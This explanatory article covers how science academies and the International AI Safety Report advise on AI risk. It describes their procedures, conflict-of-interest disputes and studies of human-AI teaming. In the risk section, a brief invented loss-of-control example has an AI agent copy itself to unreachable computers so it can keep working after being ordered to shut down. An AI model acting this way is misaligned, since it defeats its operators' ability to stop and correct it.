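# National science academy reports and joint academy statements on AI risk

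## What science academies are and how they advise on AI

A science academy is a self-governing body of scientists that elects its own members and advises government. About 150 academies belong to the InterAcademy Partnership, a global umbrella organisation, and their members include more than 30,000 scientists, engineers and health professionals in over 100 countries, according to the partnership's *About IAP*. Since 2017, academies in the United States, Britain, continental Europe, Canada and Australia have written for governments about artificial intelligence (AI), in documents ranging from book-length committee reports to joint statements of a few pages. How much a reader can rely on one of these documents depends on who agreed to it, what question it had to answer, and how capable AI was when evidence-gathering ended.

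### Elected members, self-government and a duty to advise

The US National Academy of Sciences shows this arrangement in its simplest form. Congress created it on 3 March 1863, during the Civil War, with an act of three short sections that the academy still publishes. The first section names the founders, several of them Army and Navy officers. The second lets the academy write its own constitution and rules, fill its own vacancies and elect its own members. The third requires it to investigate and report on any subject of science or art "whenever called upon by any department of the Government". The government covers the actual expenses, and the academy takes no fee. Nothing in the charter lets a department choose who answers its question.

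Two more bodies were founded under the same charter, the National Academy of Engineering in 1964 and what is now the National Academy of Medicine in 1970. The three advise together as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, or "the National Academies".

Britain's Royal Society, founded in 1660, is two centuries older and holds a royal charter. Its Fellows elect the governing Council from among themselves, according to the Royal Society's *Governance*. Under the Society's statutes (Royal Society, 2025), a candidate for election needs a certificate signed by two Fellows who know their work. Specialist committees compare the candidates, and Council puts forward at most 85 new Fellows and 24 foreign members a year, each of whom needs two thirds of the votes cast. The Society also employs policy staff, including a head of policy for data and digital technologies, according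 to *The Royal Society*, a profile from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP).

Academies elect these members for past research in any branch of science, so an academy may have few AI specialists, and academies routinely recruit them from outside. According to the National Academy of Sciences, more than 6,000 experts, both members and non-members, volunteer for US study committees each year. For example, of the ten committee members who completed the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the published list marks only two as academy members, and two others worked for IBM and Microsoft.

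An academy differs from a government agency mostly in who controls it. An agency answers to a minister or a president, and many agencies can issue binding rules, while an academy can only advise. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 gives officials a role in running the committees that advise the executive branch and opens those committees' meetings to the public. Congress settled the academy's status under the act in 1997, after an animal-welfare group, the Animal Legal Defense Fund, sued the National Academy of Sciences. It amended the act to exempt the academy from most of its requirements. The academy says it must still open most of its committees' information-gathering meetings to the public and place written submissions from outsiders in a public file.

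Think tanks also publish policy advice, but they usually hire their own analysts and have no fellowship of scientists that elects new members. A learned society, such as a professional association for physicists or computer scientists, typically admits anyone in the field who applies and pays the subscription. Such open admission would not meet the criteria in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Become a Member*, which call for an academy to choose its members on merit, through a procedure controlled by existing members or a proper selection committee.

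The InterAcademy Partnership also describes academies as free of vested political and commercial interests. This self-description needs a small qualification, because outside sponsors pay for some of the academies' work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was also a major funder of AI safety research, paid for the 2025 study of safety-critical systems, and a family fund supported a 2026 paper on cybersecurity. Academies can fairly claim independence on the basis of their procedures, which are supposed to keep sponsors from influencing the conclusions.

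### What each kind of document commits an academy to

Many publications with an academy's name on the cover do not give the academy's own conclusions, though readers, and quite often journalists, assume they do. The National Academies define their types of publication at the front of their reports, and the differences are large.

A consensus report reflects the most agreement. A committee of experts answers a written question, called the statement of task, and its members agree on findings, conclusions and usually recommendations. Outside reviewers then criticise a draft, but they do not endorse the conclusions or see the final version. The published report represents the position of the National Academies on that question, but the consensus is only among the committee's members, perhaps ten or fifteen people, because the academies do not poll their thousands of members.

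A rapid expert consultation is a shorter document in which a few specialists write on a narrow topic. The institution reviews the text before release, but the authors are responsible for the content. The statement of task for the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) rules out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice, and Bliss, England and Vigna are responsible for the paper's content. However, the paper's news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), opened with what "must" happen, which a casual reader would surely take for a recommendation.

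Workshop proceedings, such as the US National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), record what people said at a meeting. Each statement belongs to the person who made it, and the other participants, the organisers and the National Academies do not endorse it. A sentence from such a document is evidence that one expert held a view at the time of the meeting, so it is a mistake to quote it as something "the National Academies found".

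The Royal Society publishes both full reports and policy briefings under its own name. A briefing mainly explains a subject to officials and sets out the choices. *Explainable AI* (2019), for example, covers how people can find out why an AI system produced a given result.

A joint statement is a short text signed by academies from several countries, with little room for evidence or for points the signatories dispute. The best-known series comes from the science academies of the G7 countries, known together as the S7. The academy of the country hosting that year's G7 summit leads the drafting. In 2025 that was the Royal Society of Canada, and the academies submitted two statements to the Canadian government about a month before the leaders met, according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025).

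An academy can also assemble an ad hoc panel of experts, outside its standing procedures, to address a single question. The panel's paper has the authority of its members and any backing the academy chooses to add.

### Frontier AI and four kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where a general-purpose model is one that can handle many different tasks. The definition is not settled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) distinguishes a definition based on capability alone, which companies agreed to at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, from a stricter one that covers only models that might threaten public safety. The paper also reports a criticism that the term draws attention away from existing harms and towards hypothetical disasters. The capability-based definition is relative, so the frontier models of 2023 differ from those of 2026,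 and an old report on "frontier AI" may describe systems that nobody would now call advanced.

Academy documents on AI risk deal with four rather different things.

*Failure of a component* happens when a machine does damage because one of its parts relies on machine learning and makes an error. The harm is unintended, and the software need not be especially capable to cause it. For example, an automated car might hit a pedestrian because its vision software fails to recognise her. The National Academies' safety-critical study gives perception mistakes in cars as an example.

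*Misuse* is harm that people do with AI on purpose. For example, a criminal gang might have a model find a flaw in a hospital's computer network and write the code to exploit it. In such a case, the harm can come from the model working perfectly.

*Harm to society* comes from many people using AI in ordinary ways. If publishers let AI write first drafts and stop hiring junior writers, a generation may lose its route into the profession, even though no system has malfunctioned and no one has broken a law. Some authors call this "systemic risk". The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase differently, for the risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

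*Loss of control* is the most contested risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In an invented example, a company orders an AI agent to shut down, but the agent has already copied itself to computers the company can't reach and keeps working there. Loss of control can also be slower and passive, with people handing so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. This version overlaps with harm to society.

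Bengio and colleagues use three categories, putting unreliable systems and loss of control together under "malfunctions". Separating the two is more useful for reading academy reports because they call for different expertise. An engineer who can measure how often a vision system misses a pedestrian, and add a second sensor, does not necessarily know how to handle a system that works against its operators' attempts to stop it.

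The *International AI Safety Report* is the obvious comparison for academy work, though no academy produces it. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations. The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences were among the organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition.

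### How far AI had come by December 2026

A report's evidence cut-off, the date after which it considers nothing new, matters a great deal in AI. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, AI had surpassed both. It had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, an advance that *A Frugal AI Framework for India* mentions only in passing. The evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), put the best public models at tasks of up to 27 hours. That figure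 isn't directly comparable with the half-hour one, because METR requires a model to succeed only half the time, a looser standard than "reliably". On METR's measure, however, the best models had been at about one hour in March 2025, and the figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its toughest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The US study of safety-critical systems, by contrast, describes the field at the end of 2024, before METR's one-hour figure.

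### The main academy documents, 2017 to 2026

The Royal Society published *Machine Learning* in 2017. A first S7 statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, appeared in 2019. The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), which pools the work of Australia's academies, published *The Effective and Ethical Development of Artificial Intelligence* the same year. The US consensus report *Human-AI Teaming* followed in 2022, as did *Leaps and Boundaries* from the Council of Canadian Academies, which convenes expert panels to answer questions from government.

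In 2024, the Royal Society published *Science in the Age of AI*, and the S7 again addressed AI and society. The same year, SAPEA, the consortium of European academy networks that reviews evidence for the European Commission's scientific advisers, published *Successful and Timely Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Science in the EU*.

*How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) is an official overview of recent US work. It covers a 2024 expert group on AI in research, the 2025 reports *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* and *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, and the cybersecurity consultation. It does not mention the study of safety-critical systems, which is surprising for an article on AI safety. The S7 issued no statement on AI in 2026. Its statements that year were on the Arctic, satellite constellations and brain health,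 according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026).

| Year | Body and document | Question asked | Type of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Royal Society, *Machine Learning* | What could machine learning do over the next five to ten years, and what stands in its way? | Working-group report |
| 2019 | S7, *Artificial Intelligence and Society* | How will AI affect society, and how should governments respond? | Joint statement |
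| 2019 | Royal Society, *Explainable AI* | How can people find out why an AI system gave a particular result? | Policy briefing |
| 2019 | ACOLA, *The Effective and Ethical Development of Artificial Intelligence* | How can Australia develop AI to improve wellbeing? | Working-group report |
| 2021 | National Academies, *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* | How can people judge and raise the trustworthiness of AI? | Workshop proceedings |
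| 2022 | National Academies, *Human-AI Teaming* | What research do people and AI need in order to work as teams? | Consensus report |
| 2022 | Council of Canadian Academies, *Leaps and Boundaries* | What problems of law, ethics and policy does AI raise in science and engineering? | Expert panel report |
| 2024 | Royal Society, *Science in the Age of AI* | How is AI changing scientific research? | Policy report |
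| 2024 | SAPEA, *Successful and Timely Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Science in the EU* | How can the EU speed up responsible use of AI in science? | Evidence review |
| 2024 | S7, on AI and society | How should governments handle AI's effects on society? | Joint statement |
| 2024 | National Academy of Sciences, expert group on AI in research | How can scientists use AI and keep to the norms of science? | Ad hoc panel paper |
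| 2025 | National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* | What research would close the gap between machine learning and safety engineering? | Consensus report |
| 2025 | National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* | What does AI mean for work? | Consensus report |
| 2025 | National Academies, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* | What benefits and biosecurity risks does AI bring to biotechnology? | Consensus report |
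| 2025 | S7, on advanced technology and data security | How should governments handle advanced technology and protect data? | Joint statement |
| 2026 | National Academies, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* | How might AI shift the balance between attackers and defenders? | Rapid expert consultation |

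## How the US National Academies make a study, and how ad hoc panels differ

A consensus study at the US National Academies usually begins when a government agency has a question and pays for a study to answer it. Sometimes the agency is required to commission the study. In January 2026 Congress ordered NASA to contract for an expedited outside study of its recent decisions about buildings, budget and staff at one of its centres, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard*.

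Congress may request a study because an interest group lobbied for it. Goozner and Maudlin (2006) described this practice in *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies*, a critical study for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health-advocacy group. An industry group that dislikes a coming regulation may ask a friendly legislator to fund a study of the science behind it, and public-interest groups lobby for studies that might help their own causes. The Academies' procedures have to produce findings that people will believe even when they know who lobbied for the study.

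### Agreeing on the question

Staff and members of the Academies' standing boards negotiate a study's statement of task, cost and length with the sponsor. The executive committee of a governing board must then approve the task, work plan and budget. It often changes the task and occasionally rejects a study as badly framed or outside the Academies' remit, according to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*.

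The National Academies also publish principles on what work they will accept. They refuse a study if there is too little evidence, if the work looks like advocacy, or if the conclusion is foregone. They avoid projects that require value judgments, and they want a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. These rules are sensible for a body that depends on its reputation for neutrality, but they are awkward for AI, where a government may want advice about systems that nobody has built yet.

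Once the task and budget are final, the sponsor has no control over how the committee conducts the study. However, every sponsor must agree to any substantive change to the project. If a new model makes half the committee's question obsolete a year into the study, the Academies let the committee update its draft to keep up with the technology, but it needs the sponsors' agreement to change the question.

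### Choosing the committee

Staff collect suggestions for members from many sources and propose a slate. Several levels of the institution review the names, the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, and the list goes online for public comment. Members serve as individual experts, not as representatives of an employer or interest group.

Candidates fill in a disclosure form, and at their first meeting they discuss one another's interests and the balance of the group in a confidential session. Staff follow up on any issues raised there or in the public comments before members receive final approval, so a provisional member can still be removed after attending the first meeting.

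The Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. A conflict is an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect, and it normally keeps a person off the committee. The Academies expect members to have points of view, and they try to balance those views on each committee. So a computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause human extinction could sit on a committee about AI risk, and so could one who has called the idea nonsense. A computer scientist with large shareholdings in an AI company probably could not.

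### What Section 15 requires

Federal law backs up much of this procedure. When Congress exempted the academy from most of the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997, it added Section 15, which sets separate conditions for academy committees. The section now stands in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, and it takes the form of a ban on agencies. An agency may not use the advice of an academy committee that worked under an agreement with an agency unless no official managed or controlled the committee and the academy met these conditions:

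- The academy publishes the names and short biographies of the people it appoints or means to appoint, and gives the public a reasonable chance to comment.
- Appointees tell the academy about relevant conflicts of interest. The academy makes its best efforts to keep people with conflicts off the committee, unless it decides that a conflict is unavoidable and promptly discloses it.
- The academy makes its best efforts to balance the committee fairly and to ensure that the final report is its own independent judgment.
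- The public can attend meetings at which the committee gathers data from outsiders, and can see the written material that outsiders submit.
- After a closed meeting, the academy releases a short summary of who attended and what they discussed.
- The academy publishes the final report and the names of the principal outside reviewers.

There are exceptions for material that agencies can withhold under freedom-of-information law, such as classified documents.

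The law lets the academy itself judge whether a committee is balanced and whether a conflict is unavoidable. It also covers only committees that work under an agreement with an agency. A study funded only by a foundation, such as the one on safety-critical machine learning that Open Philanthropy funded, seems to fall outside it. This may not matter much in practice, because the National Academies' *Consensus Studies* states that all such studies follow policies designed to adhere to Section 15.

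### Drafting, dissent and outside review

The committee deliberates and writes in private. The Academies keep drafts confidential even after publishing the report, so an outsider can't find out which claims the committee dropped or softened.

A member who disagrees with the rest has the right to issue a dissenting opinion, and all the authors must approve the final draft before release. These rules give a single member some leverage. If one member objects to a sentence, the majority can weaken it until everybody accepts it, or keep it and print the dissent. Weakening it is probably more tempting, especially on a subject as divisive as loss of control, and the reader then sees a mild sentence with no sign of the disagreement.

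Outside review starts when every author is satisfied with the draft. Reviewers receive the full draft and the statement of task. They judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, and the National Academies tell them not to judge whether they agree with the findings. For consensus reports, the Academies also instruct reviewers to check the scope of the manuscript, which should respond to all aspects of its task "but not go beyond it or the committee's expertise".

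That criterion explains much of what academy reports on AI leave out. If a sponsor has asked about perception errors in driverless cars, the committee can't add a chapter on loss of control because its members are worried about it. The reviewers would have good grounds to tell them to take it out. A report may therefore omit a risk only because the sponsor didn't ask about it.

The criteria allow a committee to base a conclusion mainly on its collective opinion or on a value judgment, provided it says so and gives adequate reasons. The committee must also acknowledge uncertainty and address any recommendations to specific actors who have the power to carry them out. A committee with little evidence about future AI systems could therefore still draw conclusions about them, if its task allowed it.

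The committee sees the comments without the reviewers' names. It must respond to them but need not agree, and one or two outside experts, called monitors, decide whether the responses are good enough. The monitors can ask for more changes, and once they are satisfied, the Academies' Office of Peer Review decides whether to sign off. The institution may also check titles, summaries and any recommendations about budgets or statutes. The sponsor receives the report only after these steps and gets no opportunity to suggest changes. The Academies publish the reviewers' names but keep their comments secret.

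The Academies correct minor factual errors soon after releasing a report, but they will not revise or remove an older report even if the science has advanced. They may commission a new study instead. A 2022 report on AI therefore stays online without updates, and readers have to notice its date.

### Rapid expert consultations

A rapid expert consultation has reviewers but no large committee. Bliss and two colleagues wrote the 2026 paper on cybersecurity. Two of the three were university researchers, from Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the third was a member of the National Academy of Engineering from Datica Research. They worked under a standing initiative for rapid responses, so the Academies didn't have to find a new sponsor for the topic.

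All National Academies products go through outside review before release. For an earlier set of consultations in this format, from the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*, three named academics oversaw the review. They had to make sure that independent examiners had followed the Academies' standards and that the authors had carefully considered every comment.

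Three authors can agree on a text much faster than a dozen can, but they bring a narrower range of views than a full committee. If all three share a blind spot, only the reviewers can catch it. It is also less clear which conflict-of-interest rules apply. The National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* sets out separate policies for committees that develop findings, committees that plan workshops and committees that oversee the institution. The cybersecurity paper could not issue formal findings, and the group that wrote it doesn't obviously fall under any of these policies.

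### Disputes over conflicts of interest

For more than four decades, critics have complained about who sits on the Academies' committees. In 1980 the Academies' Food and Nutrition Board told Americans that they need not cut down on cholesterol and saturated fat except to keep a normal weight. Journalists then found that three members of the committee were food-company officials and two more had been consultants to egg producers. Congressional auditors reviewed the Academies again in 1998, after Section 15 took effect. They found only minor breaches of the new law, but also that 24 percent of that year's panel members came from industry.

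Goozner and Maudlin, who recount both episodes, also ran background checks for CSPI on 320 people on 21 committees. They found that at least 56, or 18 percent, had a financial tie within the previous five years to a company or industry relevant to the committee's topic. They classed at least 66 as pro-industry based on their jobs, writings, testimony or long-term funding. Only nine worked for environmental or public-interest groups or had close links to them. The Academies had disclosed industry ties on their website in only 46 percent of the cases where they existed.

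Many of the 56 scientists behind the 18 percent figure may have broken no rule, because CSPI counted ties from the past five years while the Academies disqualified people only for current ones. CSPI is also an advocacy group with opinions about industry, and it used judgment to sort scientists into "pro-industry" and other camps. It did not assess the quality of any report, and its director conceded in the preface that nobody could know whether committees with fewer conflicts of interest would have given better advice. The disclosure figure is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the Academies told the public.

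The Academies changed their conflict-of-interest rules in 2017, after publishing reports that, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some critics considered tainted by undisclosed corporate influence. They began printing members' conflicts in the reports themselves instead of only online, and they applied the same policies to their own staff. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, the Academies were still considering whether to count past relationships as conflicts and whether to change the dollar threshold.

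A February 2021 report on drug prices revived the argument. Congress had commissioned the $1.2 million study to find out whether companies overcharged by selling intravenous drugs in vials so large that patients paid for medicine that was thrown away. The committee advised Congress not to make companies pay the money back. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, then found that at least seven of the committee's 14 members had current or past drug-company ties that the report did not mention. One worked as an expert witness for a drug maker, at $875 an hour, while he served on the committee. Two other members had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable, bringing the total to at least nine.

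The Academies adopted a new policy in September 2021. POGO thought it too weak and wrote to the Academies' president with 11 proposed reforms. It objected to the rule that an asset worth less than $15,000 is not a conflict, because a member could hold just under that amount in each of any number of companies. The policy required disclosure of only five years of past relationships, while POGO wanted ten years to count and wanted those relationships to disqualify people. It also asked the Academies to stop exempting research money that a company awards "on the basis of merit" and without conditions, arguing that a scientist who relies on a company's grants still depends on the company.

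Most of what POGO criticised remains. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, as revised in January 2025, keeps the $15,000 threshold, the five-year window and the exemption for merit-based research support. Disclosure is fairly broad, though. Candidates must list unpaid advisory work, ties to organisations that have taken a public position on the subject, and their own relevant statements, including social media posts. The Academies promise to publish relevant relationships when they announce a committee's members, which is close to one of POGO's requests. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* (2024) went further, describing disclosure of funding and relationships for participants in all activities as a goal, though not a rule.

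These rules are hard to satisfy in AI because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for a handful of companies. A current job counts as a conflict, however little it pays, if the study could "directly and predictably" affect the employer's finances. A consensus committee on how to regulate frontier AI would probably have to exclude everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or declare some of their conflicts unavoidable. The wording makes it easier to include company employees when a study has less money at stake. Employees of IBM and Microsoft sat on the safety-critical committee, for example, and it is hard to predict how a research agenda would affect those companies' profits.

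Financial rules don't solve the problem of balance either. *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, by the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, criticizes the makeup of a committee on the need for primates in research. Ten of its 13 members had used animals in research, and only three had any expertise in the alternatives. An AI committee made up mostly of people who build AI would invite the same complaint, but a committee without them would know less about the subject.

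### How the International AI Safety Report works

The *International AI Safety Report* is much more the responsibility of one person. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's science minister, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it after the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as chair, has the final decision on the scope, the writers, and the content down to the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers.

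Governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice per report. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, and panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Members of a US committee have a similar right to dissent, but the panel's members are advisers, and the report can be published without their approval.

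For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union each nominated one representative, according to Bengio and colleagues. The published list of countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Some nominees hold government posts. On the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages, Canada's nominee was its Chief Science Advisor, while Brazil's was a university professor. The panel members also agree to promote the findings at home.

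Subject experts outside the team review early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups review a consolidated draft. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies among the reviewers in 2026, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the listed writers gave a leading AI developer as an affiliation. Having companies review the report but not write it is a good way to handle conflicts of interest, because the writers get the companies' knowledge without giving them a vote.

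The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", which they judge for themselves with no outside monitor checking their decisions. The writing team, under the chair's leadership, had full discretion over the content, and the governments that supported the work had no right to approve it.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, but they did not all agree to the text. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. The same disclaimer appears in the second of two shorter updates, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A US consensus committee can't distance itself from its own findings in this way. It is fair to write that the report "concludes" something, meaning that its writers judged the literature to show it, but wrong to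 write that "100 experts agree" on it.

The report's links to the British government would also be unusual for a US academy study. Britain supplies the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it, according to the UK government (2025), and most of the secretariat's named staff in 2026 worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises on who should write, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. There is no sign that officials have dictated any conclusions, and the chair makes the final decisions. But Section 15 bars a US agency from using an academy committee's advice if any federal official managed or controlled the committee, and an agency that coordinated the edits would at least have to explain why that didn't count as management or control.

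### Statements that experts convene themselves

Experts can also call a meeting, write down what they agree on and publish it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of an AI safety conference in April 2025. It lists a planning committee of eight academics and five writing coordinators, and notes that contributors spoke as individuals, not for their employers. Two of the coordinators worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, so the effort wasn't purely private.

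Such a statement can carry less independent weight than it seems to, even when its authors are excellent. Five of the 12 people in those two groups are also listed as contributors to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*: Bengio, Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper. If the two documents agree about a risk, this is partly because some of the same people worked on both. Two academy committees could also share members, but each would have had to pass a check on its balance.

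| | Consensus study | Rapid expert consultation | *International AI Safety Report* | Self-convened statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Usually a federal agency, sometimes on orders from Congress | For the cybersecurity paper, the Academies' own rapid-response initiative | The UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit | The organisers |
| Who pays | The sponsor: mostly agencies, sometimes foundations | For the cybersecurity paper, a family fund | The UK government provides operational support | The organisers or their hosts |
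| Who picks members | Academies' staff propose, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves | The Academies | The chair picks writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The organisers |
| What counts as agreement | All members approve the text, with a right to dissent | The few authors approve the text | The chair settles disputes; advisers may have objections noted | Whatever the contributors accept |
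| Who reviews | Outside experts, anonymous to the committee, with one or two monitors | Outside experts, under the Academies' review rules | Outside experts, the advisory panel, companies and civil society | Nobody, unless the organisers arrange it |
| Who may veto | The governing board before the study; members, monitors and the Office of Peer Review before release | The authors, and the Academies through review | The chair | The organisers; contributors can withdraw their names |

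### What ad hoc panels lack, and what they gain

The Academies also call their own study committees "ad hoc", because each one dissolves when its study ends. The important difference is that a permanent institution backs these committees, with rules that predate the dispute at hand. Ad hoc panels in the narrower sense, such as Bengio's, have to write their own rules or work without any.

The outside monitor is probably the most serious loss, because any author can collect comments and ignore the inconvenient ones. At the Academies, a report can't come out until someone who didn't write it is satisfied with the answers to reviewers' comments. Nobody has that job under Bengio's 2024 rules for the *International AI Safety Report*. The rules also don't provide for anonymous comments, which matters because a young researcher may hesitate to tell a Turing Award winner that a chapter is wrong.

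Those rules are also weak on conflicts of interest, since they call for transparency about contributors' interests but set no financial threshold and disqualify no one. In AI safety, the relevant interests can go beyond company shares. For example, a researcher whose institute depends on grants for work on catastrophic risk has some stake in people taking that risk seriously. The Academies' form has questions about public positions and ties to organisations that hold them, which would reveal part of this interest, but the researcher would only have to disclose it and wouldn't be excluded.

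The process is also less open. The 2024 rules do not require meetings where the public can watch evidence being presented, or a file of what outsiders submitted. Readers of a self-convened statement may not even learn who declined to sign it.

But an ad hoc panel can choose a question that no sponsor has asked. Bengio and his team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They consulted widely first, but the decision was theirs. A US committee would have needed its sponsors' consent to change its focus in that way. The chair can also use evidence that a slower-moving body might hesitate to use. The 2024 rules allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast for all of them to be. This is a considerable advantage,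 since much of what anyone knows about frontier models comes from company reports and preprints.

The panel can also publish again when things change. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year, with significant changes "on a timescale of months, sometimes weeks". The panel published its first short update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, in October 2025 and another on risk management in November. The Academies do not reopen a consensus report once they have released it, so they could match that pace only with something like a rapid consultation.

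## US studies on trustworthy AI and human-AI teams

Between 2019 and 2023 the National Academies published four main documents on whether people can depend on AI systems. Defence or intelligence bodies paid for three of them, and the sponsors' questions influenced what the documents covered. For example, the Air Force wanted to know how its people would perform once AI became part of their work, so the committee it commissioned wrote at length about bored and distracted operators and very little about systems that might work against their operators.

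### Which documents carry a consensus

The National Academies' *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* (2019) records a workshop in Berkeley on 11–12 December 2018, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence funded. The workshop covered adversarial attacks, in which someone tries to make a model fail, for example by altering an image so that the model misreads it. According to the record, Joysula Rao of IBM said that attackers are the first to exploit new technologies. Terry Boult of the University of Colorado discussed kinds of input the model has never encountered, which can cause problems even without an attacker.

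The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) is the civilian exception. It briefly describes a workshop that the Academies organised with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, on 3–4 March that year. One session, on finance, healthcare and transport, brought together people who write assessment standards and people who build the systems.

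Both documents record speakers' views, whereas the two later ones are consensus reports. An 11-member committee wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) for the Air Force Research Laboratory in a fast-track study that allowed nine months from May 2021. The National Academies produced *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) for the Department of the Air Force. This report is easy to confuse with a short workshop account from the same project, which carries a warning that it does not represent any group's consensus.

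| Document | Sponsor or partner | When the work took place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | December 2018 | Workshop record |
| *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* | NIST | March 2021 | Workshop record |
| *Human-AI Teaming* | Air Force Research Laboratory | Nine months from May 2021 | Consensus |
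| *Test and Evaluation Challenges* | Department of the Air Force | More than a year, to 2023 | Consensus |

### Why people lose track of a machine that usually works

The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming started from 30 years of research showing that people are bad at monitoring complex automation. It judged that a person and an AI system will do better together than either would alone only if the person can predict what the system will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output and take control in time.

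All of this depends on situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Someone supervising a drone might see that the fuel gauge reads 20 percent, realise that this is too little for the planned route, and foresee that the drone will have to land within the hour. A supervisor who sees the reading but doesn't work out what it means will probably step in too late.

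The National Academies cite a meta-analysis as evidence that situation awareness matters. It found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but the committee does not state how many studies looked for the link and failed to find it, so the number is weaker evidence than it seems. Mica Endsley, the best-known author on situation awareness, chaired the committee and wrote both the meta-analysis and the standard definition of the term. The committee was therefore reviewing its chair's own work, though the Academies allow members to have a point of view.

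People tend to lose situation awareness when a machine takes over their work. They pick up information while doing a job by hand, but when they only watch, they get bored or turn to other tasks, and freeing them for other tasks is often the reason for automating. When the machine fails, they notice late and then need more time to work out what went wrong. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Skills also fade, and the National Academies add that newcomers who have only supervised a task may never learn to do it.

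*Human-AI Teaming* borrows the term "lumberjack effect" for the finding that more automation improves results when it works but can worsen them when it fails. Endsley's related "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseer is to know enough to take over. An Air Force system that takes control of a fighter aircraft just before it would hit the ground has saved several lives, but the National Academies note that it may also make pilots complacent.

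Regular periods of manual work help people stay engaged and keep their skills. Leaving people in charge of part of a task also improves their awareness, though usually not enough. People are furthest out of the loop when the machine performs a whole function, from gathering the data to taking the action, which fairly describes what companies now sell as AI agents.

### Trust that matches reliability

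Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to what the system can do. Operators will accept bad advice if they trust the system too much and ignore good advice if they trust it too little.

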